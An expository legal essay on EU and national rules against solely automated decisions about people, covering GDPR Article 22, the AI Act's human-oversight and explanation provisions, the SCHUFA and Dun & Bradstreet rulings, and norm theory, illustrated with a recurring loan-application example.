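# Laws against solely automated decisions and the norm of human authority

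## What these laws restrict, and how a norm differs from a law

Several legal systems limit the decisions about people that an organisation may leave to a machine. The best known limits are Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. France had a rule of this kind as early as 1978, and the United Kingdom has added a new section, *Automated individual decision-making*, to its own version of the GDPR. These laws appear to put into writing what many people already expect, that a person should have the last word on a serious decision about another person and should answer for it, though whether they do so is disputed.

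### One loan application, three procedures

A bank can decide a woman's loan application in three ways, and she may get the same letter each time. In an automatic refusal, software estimates the risk that she will not repay and sends her a rejection letter, and nobody at the bank opens her file. In a signed score, the software produces the same estimate, and a clerk who sees little besides the number signs whatever the software recommends. In a clerk's own decision, the clerk reads the application and her account of a missed payment two years ago, treats the score as one item among several, and decides for himself.

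Laws on solely automated decisions cover decisions about a person in which no human takes a meaningful part. The automatic refusal is clearly such a decision, and the preamble to the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. These laws do not cover the clerk's own decision. The signed score is harder to classify. The Irish Data Protection Commission's public guide, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes processing as automated where it happens "without human intervention". Taken literally, that would let the bank avoid the law by having someone sign the score. Such signing is usually called rubber-stamping, which means routinely approving a machine's output without assessing the case.

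The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has ruled on a case similar to that of the signed score. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) arose after a woman in Germany was refused a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the lender negative information about her. The agency scores people by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group has. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. This argument had some merit, since, as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out, a bank employee may review the score manually. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that a score with a "determining role" in granting credit is itself the decision.

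By that reasoning, the decision is made before the clerk sees the file. The judges worried that if the score counted only as preparation, the agency would escape the rule and the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the lender generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. The ruling does not settle every case in which a person signs off on a score. It concerned an agency and a lender that were separate organisations, and the judges did not specify how much a clerk must do before a score stops being decisive. Lawyers discuss that question using the term "meaningful human involvement", which means participation by someone with the information, competence, time and power to change the outcome before it takes effect.

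### The two EU provisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that affect them significantly. It allows some exceptions, with safeguards. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how it uses personal data. In the loan case, that may be the bank, the credit agency or both. The CJEU reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so the bank can be in breach even if the applicant never invokes her right.

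Lawyers distinguish two designs for these laws. A prohibition with exceptions makes solely automated decisions unlawful unless a listed ground applies. A permission with safeguards makes them lawful, provided that the organisation informs the person and lets her obtain a review. The difference matters less once a bank has found an exception that fits, because under either design a human may then become involved only after the decision. In review on request, a human examines an automated decision that already stands, and does so only if the affected person asks.

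The AI Act's rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to high-risk systems, which are AI systems in uses that the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, credit scoring or welfare. The provider, the organisation that makes the system, must design it so that the people overseeing it in use can follow how it is working, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must carry out some of the oversight measures. The article also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, particularly in systems that make recommendations to human decision-makers.

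So Article 14 applies to the scoring software in all three versions of the loan, including the one where the clerk decides, which Article 22 does not cover. But Article 14 does not forbid the bank from letting the software refuse her.

### What a norm is

Political scientists define a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity" (Finnemore and Sikkink, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, 1998). The human-authority norm is the shared expectation that consequential decisions about people are made, or can be overruled, by a person who is accountable for them. It applies to banks, employers, welfare offices and anyone else with power over applicants.

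On this account, a norm differs from other rules in its quality of "oughtness". People disapprove of those who break it and praise those who keep it, though compliance draws no reaction if people have absorbed the norm deeply enough. A norm can therefore exist while some people ignore it, and the best evidence for it is often the excuses they give. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which explained at length why it had to keep using land mines in Korea. It would not have needed to explain this without an emerging norm against the mines. By the same reasoning, a bank that assures customers that a member of staff looks at every application is acknowledging an expectation of human review, whether or not the review takes place.

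Norms also differ from principles. Finnemore (2017) observes in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* that a norm ties particular actors to particular conduct, while a principle can leave open who has to do what. The idea that information should be free is a principle, and one might say the same of the idea that humans should remain in control of machines. The latter becomes a norm when the people concerned agree, for example, that a loan officer must be able to overturn the score and must give reasons for the result.

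Laws and norms only partly overlap. Programmers have firm shared ideas of what good software looks like, which have little or no legal standing. Copyright is law nearly everywhere, but people who share files have largely ignored it. Finnemore gives another example, Saudi Arabia's signature on the UN convention against discrimination against women. Codification, the writing of a norm into binding law, lets the state enforce the expectation and spells out whose duty it is. Lawmakers sometimes legislate because the norm is weak and they hope to create it. But enacting a belief does not make people share it, so the existence of Article 22 is poor evidence of what bankers think they owe to applicants.

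### The life cycle of a norm, and where codification falls in it

Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages in the development of a successful norm. In the first, emergence, committed advocates whom they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others that an accepted practice is wrong. If they win over a critical mass, the norm passes a tipping point and the second stage, the cascade, begins. Others then adopt the norm in quick succession, more because they want to belong and be well thought of than because they have been persuaded. In the last stage, internalisation, people and organisations follow the norm as a matter of course.

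Their main example is women's suffrage. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took more than eighty years for twenty countries, about a third of those then existing, to give women the vote. The tipping point came around 1930. Some forty-eight countries followed in the next twenty years, many without any domestic campaign. Hardly anyone discusses women's suffrage today, which is a sign that the norm has been internalised.

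Finnemore and Sikkink's theory concerns states, so applying it to banks and welfare offices requires some care. Nobody has shown that once a third of lenders adopt a norm, the rest will follow. But Finnemore and Sikkink note that American legal scholars had found much the same process within a single country, for example in how Southern gentlemen gave up duelling.

Codification usually comes between emergence and cascade. The two authors use the wider term "institutionalisation", which covers the rules of international organisations as well as law. In most cases, they argue, an emerging norm must enter formal rules before it can reach the tipping point, because the rules settle what the norm requires and what counts as a breach. But they do not think this step is necessary in every case, and it can come late, as with women's suffrage, which was spreading fast before any worldwide body had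 rules on it. Many norms do not complete the cycle because they stall before the tipping point.

A norm can be internalised after it is codified, before it, or never, and the statute could read the same in each case. The bank in the earlier example might set up a review desk and train its loan officers only because the law obliges it to, yet fifteen years later no manager there would consider sending out a refusal that nobody had read. Finnemore and Sikkink describe this route when they write about habit, professional training, and new procedures that change people's convictions without anyone having planned it. Alternatively, loan officers may always have read the files, and the legislature merely wrote down their custom, much as, in Finnemore's account, best practices among computer security professionals were later written into law. Or the bank may never internalise the norm, and simply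 employ someone to sign for as long as the law stands.

García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, uses the prohibition of torture to challenge the assumption that compliance becomes almost automatic once a norm is internalised. She considers a norm internalised when those concerned recognise it as valid, in law and in their own culture, even if they still argue about how it applies. She also adds a fourth stage, regression, since norms can become obsolete, change or give way to others. This seems right, and it avoids demanding too much of a norm. A few banks that cheat do not refute the human-authority norm, though it would be more damaging if they saw no reason to hide what they were doing.

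### Three views and four tests

Some people think these laws codify a norm that people should have authority over machines. Others think the laws make automation acceptable, because the exceptions allow machines to decide and a token review makes the result look like a human decision. A third group thinks who made a decision matters less than whether the person affected can contest it and have it corrected.

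Choosing among these views requires a way to tell an internalised norm from a formality. Scholars of international relations have no agreed measure for this. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a survey of their work, lists several dimensions they use, often in combination: a norm's legal character and its place in institutions, compliance and implementation, and concordance, which is roughly the degree to which the parties accept the norm in what they say and do. Four tests along these lines suit the laws on automated decisions, and each has its own section below.

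One question is whether the law requires a person to take a real part in the decision. If a bank can comply by having an employee sign an automated score, the law requires only a formality, and it hardly matters how faithfully banks carry it out. Judges and regulators largely settle this question when they define meaningful involvement.

Another question is whether human review changes outcomes. A clerk may have all the authority the law requires and never use it. The reversal rate alone can mislead, because a clerk who overturns nothing may not be checking the decisions or may be working with excellent software. It is more informative to look at what reviewers do when the software is wrong, and experiments can test whether automation bias leads them to accept its errors. Those who care most about the right to contest decisions will instead want to know how many refusals are overturned after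 the applicant objects.

Another question is whether organisations comply without being forced. In *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?*, the legal scholar Koh (1999) separates four ways in which conduct can match a rule. People may match it by coincidence, conform when it is convenient but feel no obligation when it is not, comply to gain a reward or avoid a penalty, or obey because they have made the rule part of their own values. Koh's example is a driver doing 100 miles an hour who slows to 60 on seeing a police car, and so complies with the speed limit without having internalised it. A small lender that owns no scoring software keeps within Article 22 by coincidence, while a large one that adds a clerk the week after a fine is complying to avoid a penalty, like the driver. This test is hard to apply because the best evidence would come from places where no inspector is looking,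 which enforcement records don't cover.

The last test is whether lawmakers keep the rule when it becomes costly. A duty to employ human decision-makers costs a bank nothing extra while it needs them anyway, but becomes expensive once software can do the work in a second. Lawmakers can, however, amend the rule without abandoning the norm. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues found in *International Norm Disputes* (2023) that norms tend to weaken when challengers dispute their core claims, but stay robust when the dispute is over how to apply them and does not become permanent. A proposal to exempt very small loans would be a dispute over application, while a proposal that nobody need answer for a refusal would challenge the norm's core. The EU is now having such an argument. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), member states agreed in October 2026 on a position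 for simplifying data protection rules. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the package, which would amend the GDPR, now goes to negotiation between the EU's institutions.

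## GDPR Article 22: the rule, its exceptions and its safeguards

Article 22, which the European Commission has proposed to amend, has four paragraphs. The first gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The second lists three exceptions, the third requires controllers to offer certain safeguards, and the fourth restricts the use of sensitive data. Lawyers dispute almost every phrase, and Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, blame the drafting.

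### The three conditions

The CJEU reads the rule as applying only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges interpret the word broadly. It clearly covers a lender's refusal. A fingerprint lock on an office door is a borderline case, because it admits one employee and keeps another out, but only by comparing a print with a stored copy. A German practitioner's commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, excludes such checks because they do not evaluate the person. Article 22(1) does not contain this limit. The commentary derives it from the preamble and the GDPR's definition of profiling, and Thouvenin and colleagues note that scholars disagree about it.

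Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, uses a Finnish case to show that a one-line rule counts as "automated processing" just as a machine-learning model does. In 2019 the Finnish data protection ombudsman found that the lender Svea Ekonomi came under Article 22 because it automatically excluded credit applicants by an age threshold. The ombudsman added that age does not indicate whether somebody can or will pay.

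Mike's borderline case for "solely" is a Portuguese university that planned to use software to watch students through their webcams during exams and score how likely they were to be cheating. Professors would then decide whether to investigate. The university argued that Article 22 therefore did not apply, but in 2021 the Portuguese authority disagreed, because the professors had no guidance on how to read the scores and might routinely confirm them. In the same year, the Spanish authority found that Caixabank's customer profiling fell outside the article because employees used their own judgement in each credit decision. It still fined the bank a total of €6 million under other GDPR rules, which apply even when Article 22 does not, for processing customers' data without valid consent and telling them too little about the profiles.

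The condition about effects is the vaguest. A legal effect changes somebody's rights or contractual position. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the examples of cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit. Refusing credit is the standard clear example of a similarly significant effect, while most online advertising falls below the threshold. Many decisions fall between these two. One Austrian dispute concerned a mobile phone contract at €10 a month, and the CJEU treated it as an automated decision without discussing whether so small a contract was significant enough.

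Platform work is harder still to classify. Mike distinguishes between failing to offer a worker one particular job, which he puts below the threshold, and flagging or downranking the worker, which changes which jobs they see in future. This distinction seems sensible, though losing enough single jobs may affect a worker just as much. An Amsterdam court did not need the distinction in 2021, when it held that the ride-hailing company Ola came under Article 22 because it automatically judged rides invalid and deducted money from drivers for them.

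### A prohibition, or a right that people must invoke

The word "right" in the first paragraph of Article 22 caused a long dispute over whether the article prohibits the decisions it covers or gives people a right that they must invoke. Suppose a lender automatically refuses ten thousand applicants, no exception applies, and nobody complains. If Article 22 is a prohibition, the lender has broken it ten thousand times and a regulator can fine it. If applicants must invoke the right, the lender has not broken the article and only has to have a person decide when an applicant objects.

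Thouvenin and colleagues argued for the second reading, and the text gave them a good case. Most if not all language versions of the article use the word "right", and it appears in a chapter called "Rights of the data subject". Elsewhere, the GDPR requires controllers to tell people about automated decisions "referred to in Article 22(1)", which would be odd if the law prohibited those decisions. The GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 directive, also referred to a right, although member states interpreted it differently. Austria, Belgium, Germany and Finland turned it into a prohibition, and the United Kingdom turned it into a right to object.

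The best textual argument for reading Article 22 as a prohibition is that it makes an exception for explicit consent. If people had to object to be protected, anyone content with an automated decision could stay silent, and the exception would be unnecessary. Thouvenin and colleagues, who reject this reading, admit that the argument is powerful. Their opponents also cited the EU's parallel directive on police data, which uses the word "prohibited", but that special rule for the police may show only that lawmakers used explicit wording when they wanted a prohibition.

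The Article 29 Working Party, the body in which the EU's data protection authorities then met, called Article 22(1) a prohibition in guidelines that it adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the guidelines in May 2018. One Austrian court and two Dutch courts also treated the provision as a prohibition, without giving reasons. The CJEU settled the question in December 2023, when it held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (the SCHUFA judgment) that the provision is a prohibition.

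The judges relied mostly on the article's purpose, which is to protect people from the particular risks of automated processing, and did not work through the textual arguments. Mike gives a more practical reason. If people first had to learn that a machine had made the decision and then object, the burden would fall on those least able to bear it. That argument is more convincing than anything in the wording, since it is hard to see how a right to object would help an applicant who believes that a person read her form.

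### What the exceptions let through

The exception most useful to private companies lets a controller automate a decision that is "necessary for entering into, or performance of, a contract" with the person affected. The regulators read "necessary" narrowly. According to Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR*, a credit check before a contract will not always meet the standard, and the controller must consider whether it could reach the same result by less intrusive means. But the regulators also accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to draw up a shortlist.

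The shortlist example permits a good deal of automation. If volume alone can make software necessary, any large online lender has at least a partial argument for automating its decisions, and the argument gets stronger the fewer people the lender employs. The CJEU has not said how far this argument applies to credit scoring, because the German court in the SCHUFA case considered only the exception for national law. Boardman and Lölfing's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* says only that one could argue that the decision is necessary for the lender and the customer to conclude a contract. A credit agency might try the same argument. The exception mentions a contract with "a" controller, and before the judgment a writer at GRC World Forums asked whether an agency could therefore rely on the bank's contract with the customer. If it can, the prohibition would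 require little of agencies beyond providing safeguards.

The second exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, provided that the law also protects the people affected. The GDPR's preamble gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as examples. How much automation this permits depends on each legislature.

Germany has used the exception for national law to allow some automated decisions on insurance claims. Under section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act, an insurer may settle a claim automatically if it grants what the policyholder asked for, since the legislature evidently saw little danger in automated approvals. An insurer may also refuse all or part of a claim automatically where it applies binding fee scales for medical treatment, so software can cut a dentist's bill to the official rate. If it refuses, the insurer must offer the policyholder a human review,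 hear her view and let her contest the result, and it must tell her about these rights no later than in the refusal letter.

France uses the exception for public bodies. Article 47 of its data protection act allows an administrative authority to take individual decisions by algorithm, but not on the basis of sensitive data. The authority must understand the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case. A fully automated decision is void unless it carries a notice that an algorithm produced it, and officials may not decide an administrative appeal by algorithm alone. In 2018 the French Constitutional Council upheld these rules but added that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control. An authority can therefore still automate the calculation of an allowance from a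 fixed scale, but it could not leave the decision to a system that keeps learning by itself from past cases.

The third exception is explicit consent. In principle it could cover almost any decision, but consent is valid under the GDPR only if people give it freely. Boardman and Lölfing point out that people who refuse automated credit scoring will probably suffer for it, which makes consent to it invalid. A lender can avoid this problem by offering a real alternative, such as an answer from a member of staff within a few days. But the lender saves money whenever a customer chooses the automated decision, so it has a reason to make the alternative slow, and nobody has established how slow it can be before the choice is no longer free.

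### Safeguards and sensitive data

A controller that relies on contract or consent must give the person at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 leaves the choice of "suitable measures" to the legislature. But the CJEU held in SCHUFA that such a law must provide for the same three rights, and must also require sound statistical methods, steps to reduce and correct errors, and protection against discrimination. The minimum safeguards are therefore nearly the same under every exception, and they require review only when the person requests it.

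The fourth paragraph restricts the use of special categories of data. These are data that show a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religion or philosophical convictions, or whether they belong to a trade union. Genetic data, biometric data that identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation also count. Even where an exception applies, a controller may base an automated decision on such data only if suitable safeguards are in place and either the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. An online lender that relies on the contract exception may therefore let its software consider an applicant's salary, but not her diagnosis. Health insurers would find it hard to operate under that limit, and the German provision expressly allows them to process health data.

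### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

After being refused a loan, OQ, the woman in the SCHUFA case, wanted to see the data the agency held on her and have false entries erased. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent (Genicot 2023, *To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog) and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. She complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

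The judges found that all three conditions were met. They read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, which satisfied the condition of solely automated processing. The score also had a significant effect, because banks that received a low one almost always refused the loan.

The bank's reliance on the score thus matters only under the third condition. The judges had applied "solely automated" to the agency, where no human took part, rather than to the bank and its staff. Genicot finds it curious that they seem to have swapped the first and third conditions. As a result, a bank clerk's signature does not exempt the agency from Article 22 as long as the bank draws strongly on the score.

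They supported this reading by arguing that the applicant could otherwise be left without an explanation from either the agency or the bank. This argument is strong where three parties are involved, but it has less force where a bank builds its own scoring software, since the customer then knows whom to ask and the bank has the explanation.

The "draws strongly" test remains loose. Boardman and Lölfing question the factual premise, because agencies' contracts usually require lenders to consider other factors besides the score. But such clauses are weak evidence of what loan departments do, and the Wiesbaden court had found that they did otherwise. Genicot raises a more serious objection. The same score can be a decision when one bank buys it and only information when another does, yet the agency has to inform people before it processes their data, when it cannot know how a buyer will use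 the result. He suggests treating every credit score as a decision, and mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how the scores are used. His proposal would spare applicants from having to prove how a bank used a score, but it would also extend the prohibition to scores that hardly influence anyone's decision.

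Under the judgment, SCHUFA's scores needed an exception to the prohibition if they counted as decisions. The only possible exception before the Wiesbaden court was section 31 of the German data protection act. The judges seriously doubted that the section was compatible with EU law, because it regulates how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to them, but observed that if the section was incompatible, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and in breach of the prohibition.

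Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, finds that German civil courts mostly kept to their old case law on scoring after this and produced new arguments for it. She contrasts Germany with France, where private agencies may not collect data on consumers at all.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: the explanation owed

People who want to contest a score need to know how it came about. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what the controller must tell them. A phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10 contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

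An Austrian court held in 2019 that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, was satisfied even though the agency had disclosed nothing more. CK sued again. The court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data would have been assigned the same value. The expert also thought the agency should give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

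The CJEU chose a less technical reading of Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to their data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The judges read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the controller actually applied. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose is to let people express their view and contest the decision. Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step meets this standard. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

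Such counterfactual explanations are easy to understand and can be very useful. If CK learns that she would have passed but for a bill recorded as unpaid, she can prove that she paid it. Others are true but useless, such as that she would have passed if she had been fifteen years older. A controller can also choose, from many possible changes, to disclose the one least embarrassing to it. The judgment helps somewhat, because it requires the agency to explain why the result it had shown CK differed from the profile that led to her refusal.

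Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU ruled that a controller claiming a secret must show the material to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. A national law may not exclude access as a general rule, as an Austrian provision did. Mike warns that selective disclosure can still leave people with too little information to detect errors or bias. Alongside the ruling, he discusses the Swedish authority's 2022 decision to fine the payment company Klarna. Klarna had listed the types of data behind its credit decisions, but the authority also wanted it to state which circumstances always led to a refusal.

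According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on four claims against SCHUFA. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SCHUFA won all four appeals and that a court in Dresden must hear the cases again. But the judges rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining the weights would give away a protected algorithm. Where a score really decided whether a bank or shop would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data, such as past defaults or the length of a credit history, and how it weighed the ratings against each other.

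The outcome therefore depends on whether the score was decisive, which raises again the problem of what "draws strongly" means. A consumer rarely knows how a bank uses a score. The Federal Court of Justice named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers, which should help future claimants. It also doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. A consumer may therefore be unable to get an explanation of her score until a lender has used it against her. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), warns against dismissing the rulings as outdated just because SCHUFA is already replacing the old scoring model.

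### Where a decision can hide

SCHUFA's score was one hidden decision, and there can be others. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) examine multi-stage processes that mix automated and manual steps, and find five complications. Hildebrandt, reviewing the paper in Jotwell, takes these to show a gap between the harm that automation at an early stage can do and the scope of Article 22.

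One is selective automation. A bank may truthfully report that its staff examine most applications, while its software rejects the lowest-scoring tenth on its own. The applicants in that tenth, who most need human involvement, get none, even though the process as a whole includes plenty of it.

It can also be unclear which step in a process is the decision. In a loan process, it could be the score, the cut-off that a manager set a year ago, or the letter of refusal. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a score can count as a decision, but the judgment does not settle how many earlier steps might also count. Binns and Veale also ask whether significance depends on what a system could do to people or on what it did to the person concerned. The same software can approve one applicant and refuse the next, so if only actual effects matter, the controller cannot tell whether Article 22 applies until it has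 the result, although it has duties to fulfil before then.

The remaining two complications concern steps taken before a human is involved. First, software can rule out outcomes so early that even a conscientious clerk has little left to decide, for instance by choosing which applications reach the clerk and which interest rates appear on the screen. Second, lawyers who concentrate on the final step may overlook how much the earlier steps shaped it. Binns and Veale conclude that courts and regulators will struggle to find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic systems.

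Mike is more hopeful. He argues that courts can add up a series of small automated steps and apply Article 22 if their combined effect on somebody's livelihood or access to credit is large enough. This would stop a company from avoiding the rule by splitting up a decision. It would do less for clarity, because the company still would not know in advance how many steps make a decision. Westphal (2025), in *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring*, reported that a dispute between an Austrian consumer group and an online retailer had gone to the CJEU, giving the court an opportunity to say more. The case concerns automated credit checks of the kind that can determine which payment options a shopper sees.

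### The loan application under Article 22

The woman whose loan application the bank refuses automatically can easily show that Article 22 applies, because there was a decision, no human took part, and a refusal of credit is significant. The bank then needs an exception. If it has loan officers in its branches, it will find it hard to show that automation was necessary for the contract, whereas an online-only lender has a better chance. Her consent will help the bank only if she could have chosen a human decision without losing out. In Germany, section 31 is a doubtful basis for an exception. If the software treated her sick pay as a sign of illness, the contract exception would not be enough, because that is health data.

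If an exception applies, the bank may reject a loan applicant by a solely automated decision, and no person has to read her file until she asks for human review. She may ask for an explanation and learn that she would have got the loan if she had not missed a payment two years ago. She can then write to the bank, describe what happened, and insist that a person consider it.

If a clerk signs off on the score, how Article 22 applies depends on who produced it. If the bank bought the score from an agency and draws strongly on it, the score is itself a decision, so the agency needs its own exception and owes the applicant the explanation. If the bank's own software produced the score, the SCHUFA reasoning fits less well, and the applicant would have to show that the clerk's part in the decision was not meaningful.

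Article 22 does not apply when the clerk reads the application and makes up his own mind, but the bank must still handle the applicant's data fairly and lawfully. It is less certain whether the GDPR entitles her to an explanation of the score. Mike notes that national courts disagree on whether that right extends beyond Article 22, so she may have to rely on the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which separately requires explanations of creditworthiness assessments.

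## The EU AI Act: human oversight of high-risk systems

The AI Act regulates the bank's scoring software even when a clerk uses his own judgment to make the decision, in which case Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover both banks and software makers, will not take effect until December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

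### What the provider must build

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The risks include those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a bank using a score designed for small consumer loans to decide on mortgages.

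A provider can build oversight measures into the software, specify measures for the bank to carry out, or do both. A built-in measure might be a screen that holds back every refusal until an officer confirms it, while a measure for the bank might be a weekly check of a sample of refusals. Either way, the provider chooses the measures before it sells the system, perhaps without having seen how a loan department works. The measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy.

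The article then lists what the overseer must be able to do. A loan officer, for example, must understand the software's abilities and limits well enough to notice when something goes wrong, such as refusals doubling overnight. She must be able to stay aware of automation bias and interpret a score correctly. She must also be able to decide not to use the software in a particular case, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

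These are all abilities. Article 14 does not require the officer to open any particular file, and the provider has to secure the abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Awareness of automation bias is probably the hardest to check. An inspector can confirm that the screen shows a warning, but it would take experiments to find out whether the warning affects the officer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough, and that compliance tests will be complex to develop.

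### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately checked and confirmed it. This is the only case in which Article 14 makes a human check a condition of the decision. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A member state can therefore exempt its police, but it cannot exempt a company that runs a stadium.

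The European Commission's *Article 26* has a separate rule for systems that identify people after the event, for example from recorded footage. The police may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of such a system. This is the AI Act's closest counterpart to Article 22, and the word "solely" is a weak point in both.

### The people who oversee

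Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It does not mention time. If a bank gives a well-trained officer full power to reverse refusals but 400 of them to review each day, it could argue that it has complied, and a regulator could answer that "necessary support" includes enough hours to do the job. The bank can also organise its own staff when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. Unless those measures specify otherwise, it can decide how many overseers to employ and whether they see a file before or after the letter goes out.

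Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank meets the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules of financial services law. Most deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. An inspector could use these logs to see how often staff overrode the system, if the provider designed it to record overrides.

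### What the affected person can ask for

A deployer that uses a listed high-risk system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that it is using the system. If they ask, the deployer must also give them a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). This right to an explanation applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers all the listed uses except critical infrastructure.

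Because Article 86 omits the word "solely", it also covers decisions that the deployer based only partly on the system's output. The applicant can therefore ask for an explanation even if a clerk weighed the score against everything else in her file, which the GDPR may not allow her to do. The bank can also give this explanation without knowing how an outside agency calculated the score. The judges in the SCHUFA case were worried that a bank would lack that knowledge.

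But the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A contribution to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the right may have limited practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of the equivalent right in the GDPR. Article 86 may add little for loans, which the Consumer Credit Directive already covers, and more for a job applicant whom a manager rejected after looking at a software ranking. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Article 86 itself does not give them a right to have the decision reconsidered.

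The right to an explanation applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left that date unchanged but postponed the article that classifies systems as high-risk. Until December 2027, a deployer could therefore argue that no listed system is high-risk yet, so it owes nobody an explanation.

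### Systems that only prepare a decision

A provider avoids the oversight duties altogether if its system is not high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts a system in a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The exemption applies where the provider intends the system to do one of four things:

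- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

In a loan department, software that sorts incoming letters would probably meet the first condition, and software that translates a foreign payslip for the clerk would probably meet the last.

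A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Credit scoring is profiling, so SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied information to the real decision-maker would not exempt it. The profiling rule makes the exemption narrower than it looks, because software can hardly rank or screen applicants without evaluating them.

Providers have a good reason to call software preparatory if it does not profile anyone. They make the assessment themselves, and a favourable one exempts them from the requirements for high-risk systems, including oversight. Yet, as Binns and Veale pointed out about Article 22 of the GDPR, an early step can rule out outcomes before a clerk sees the file.

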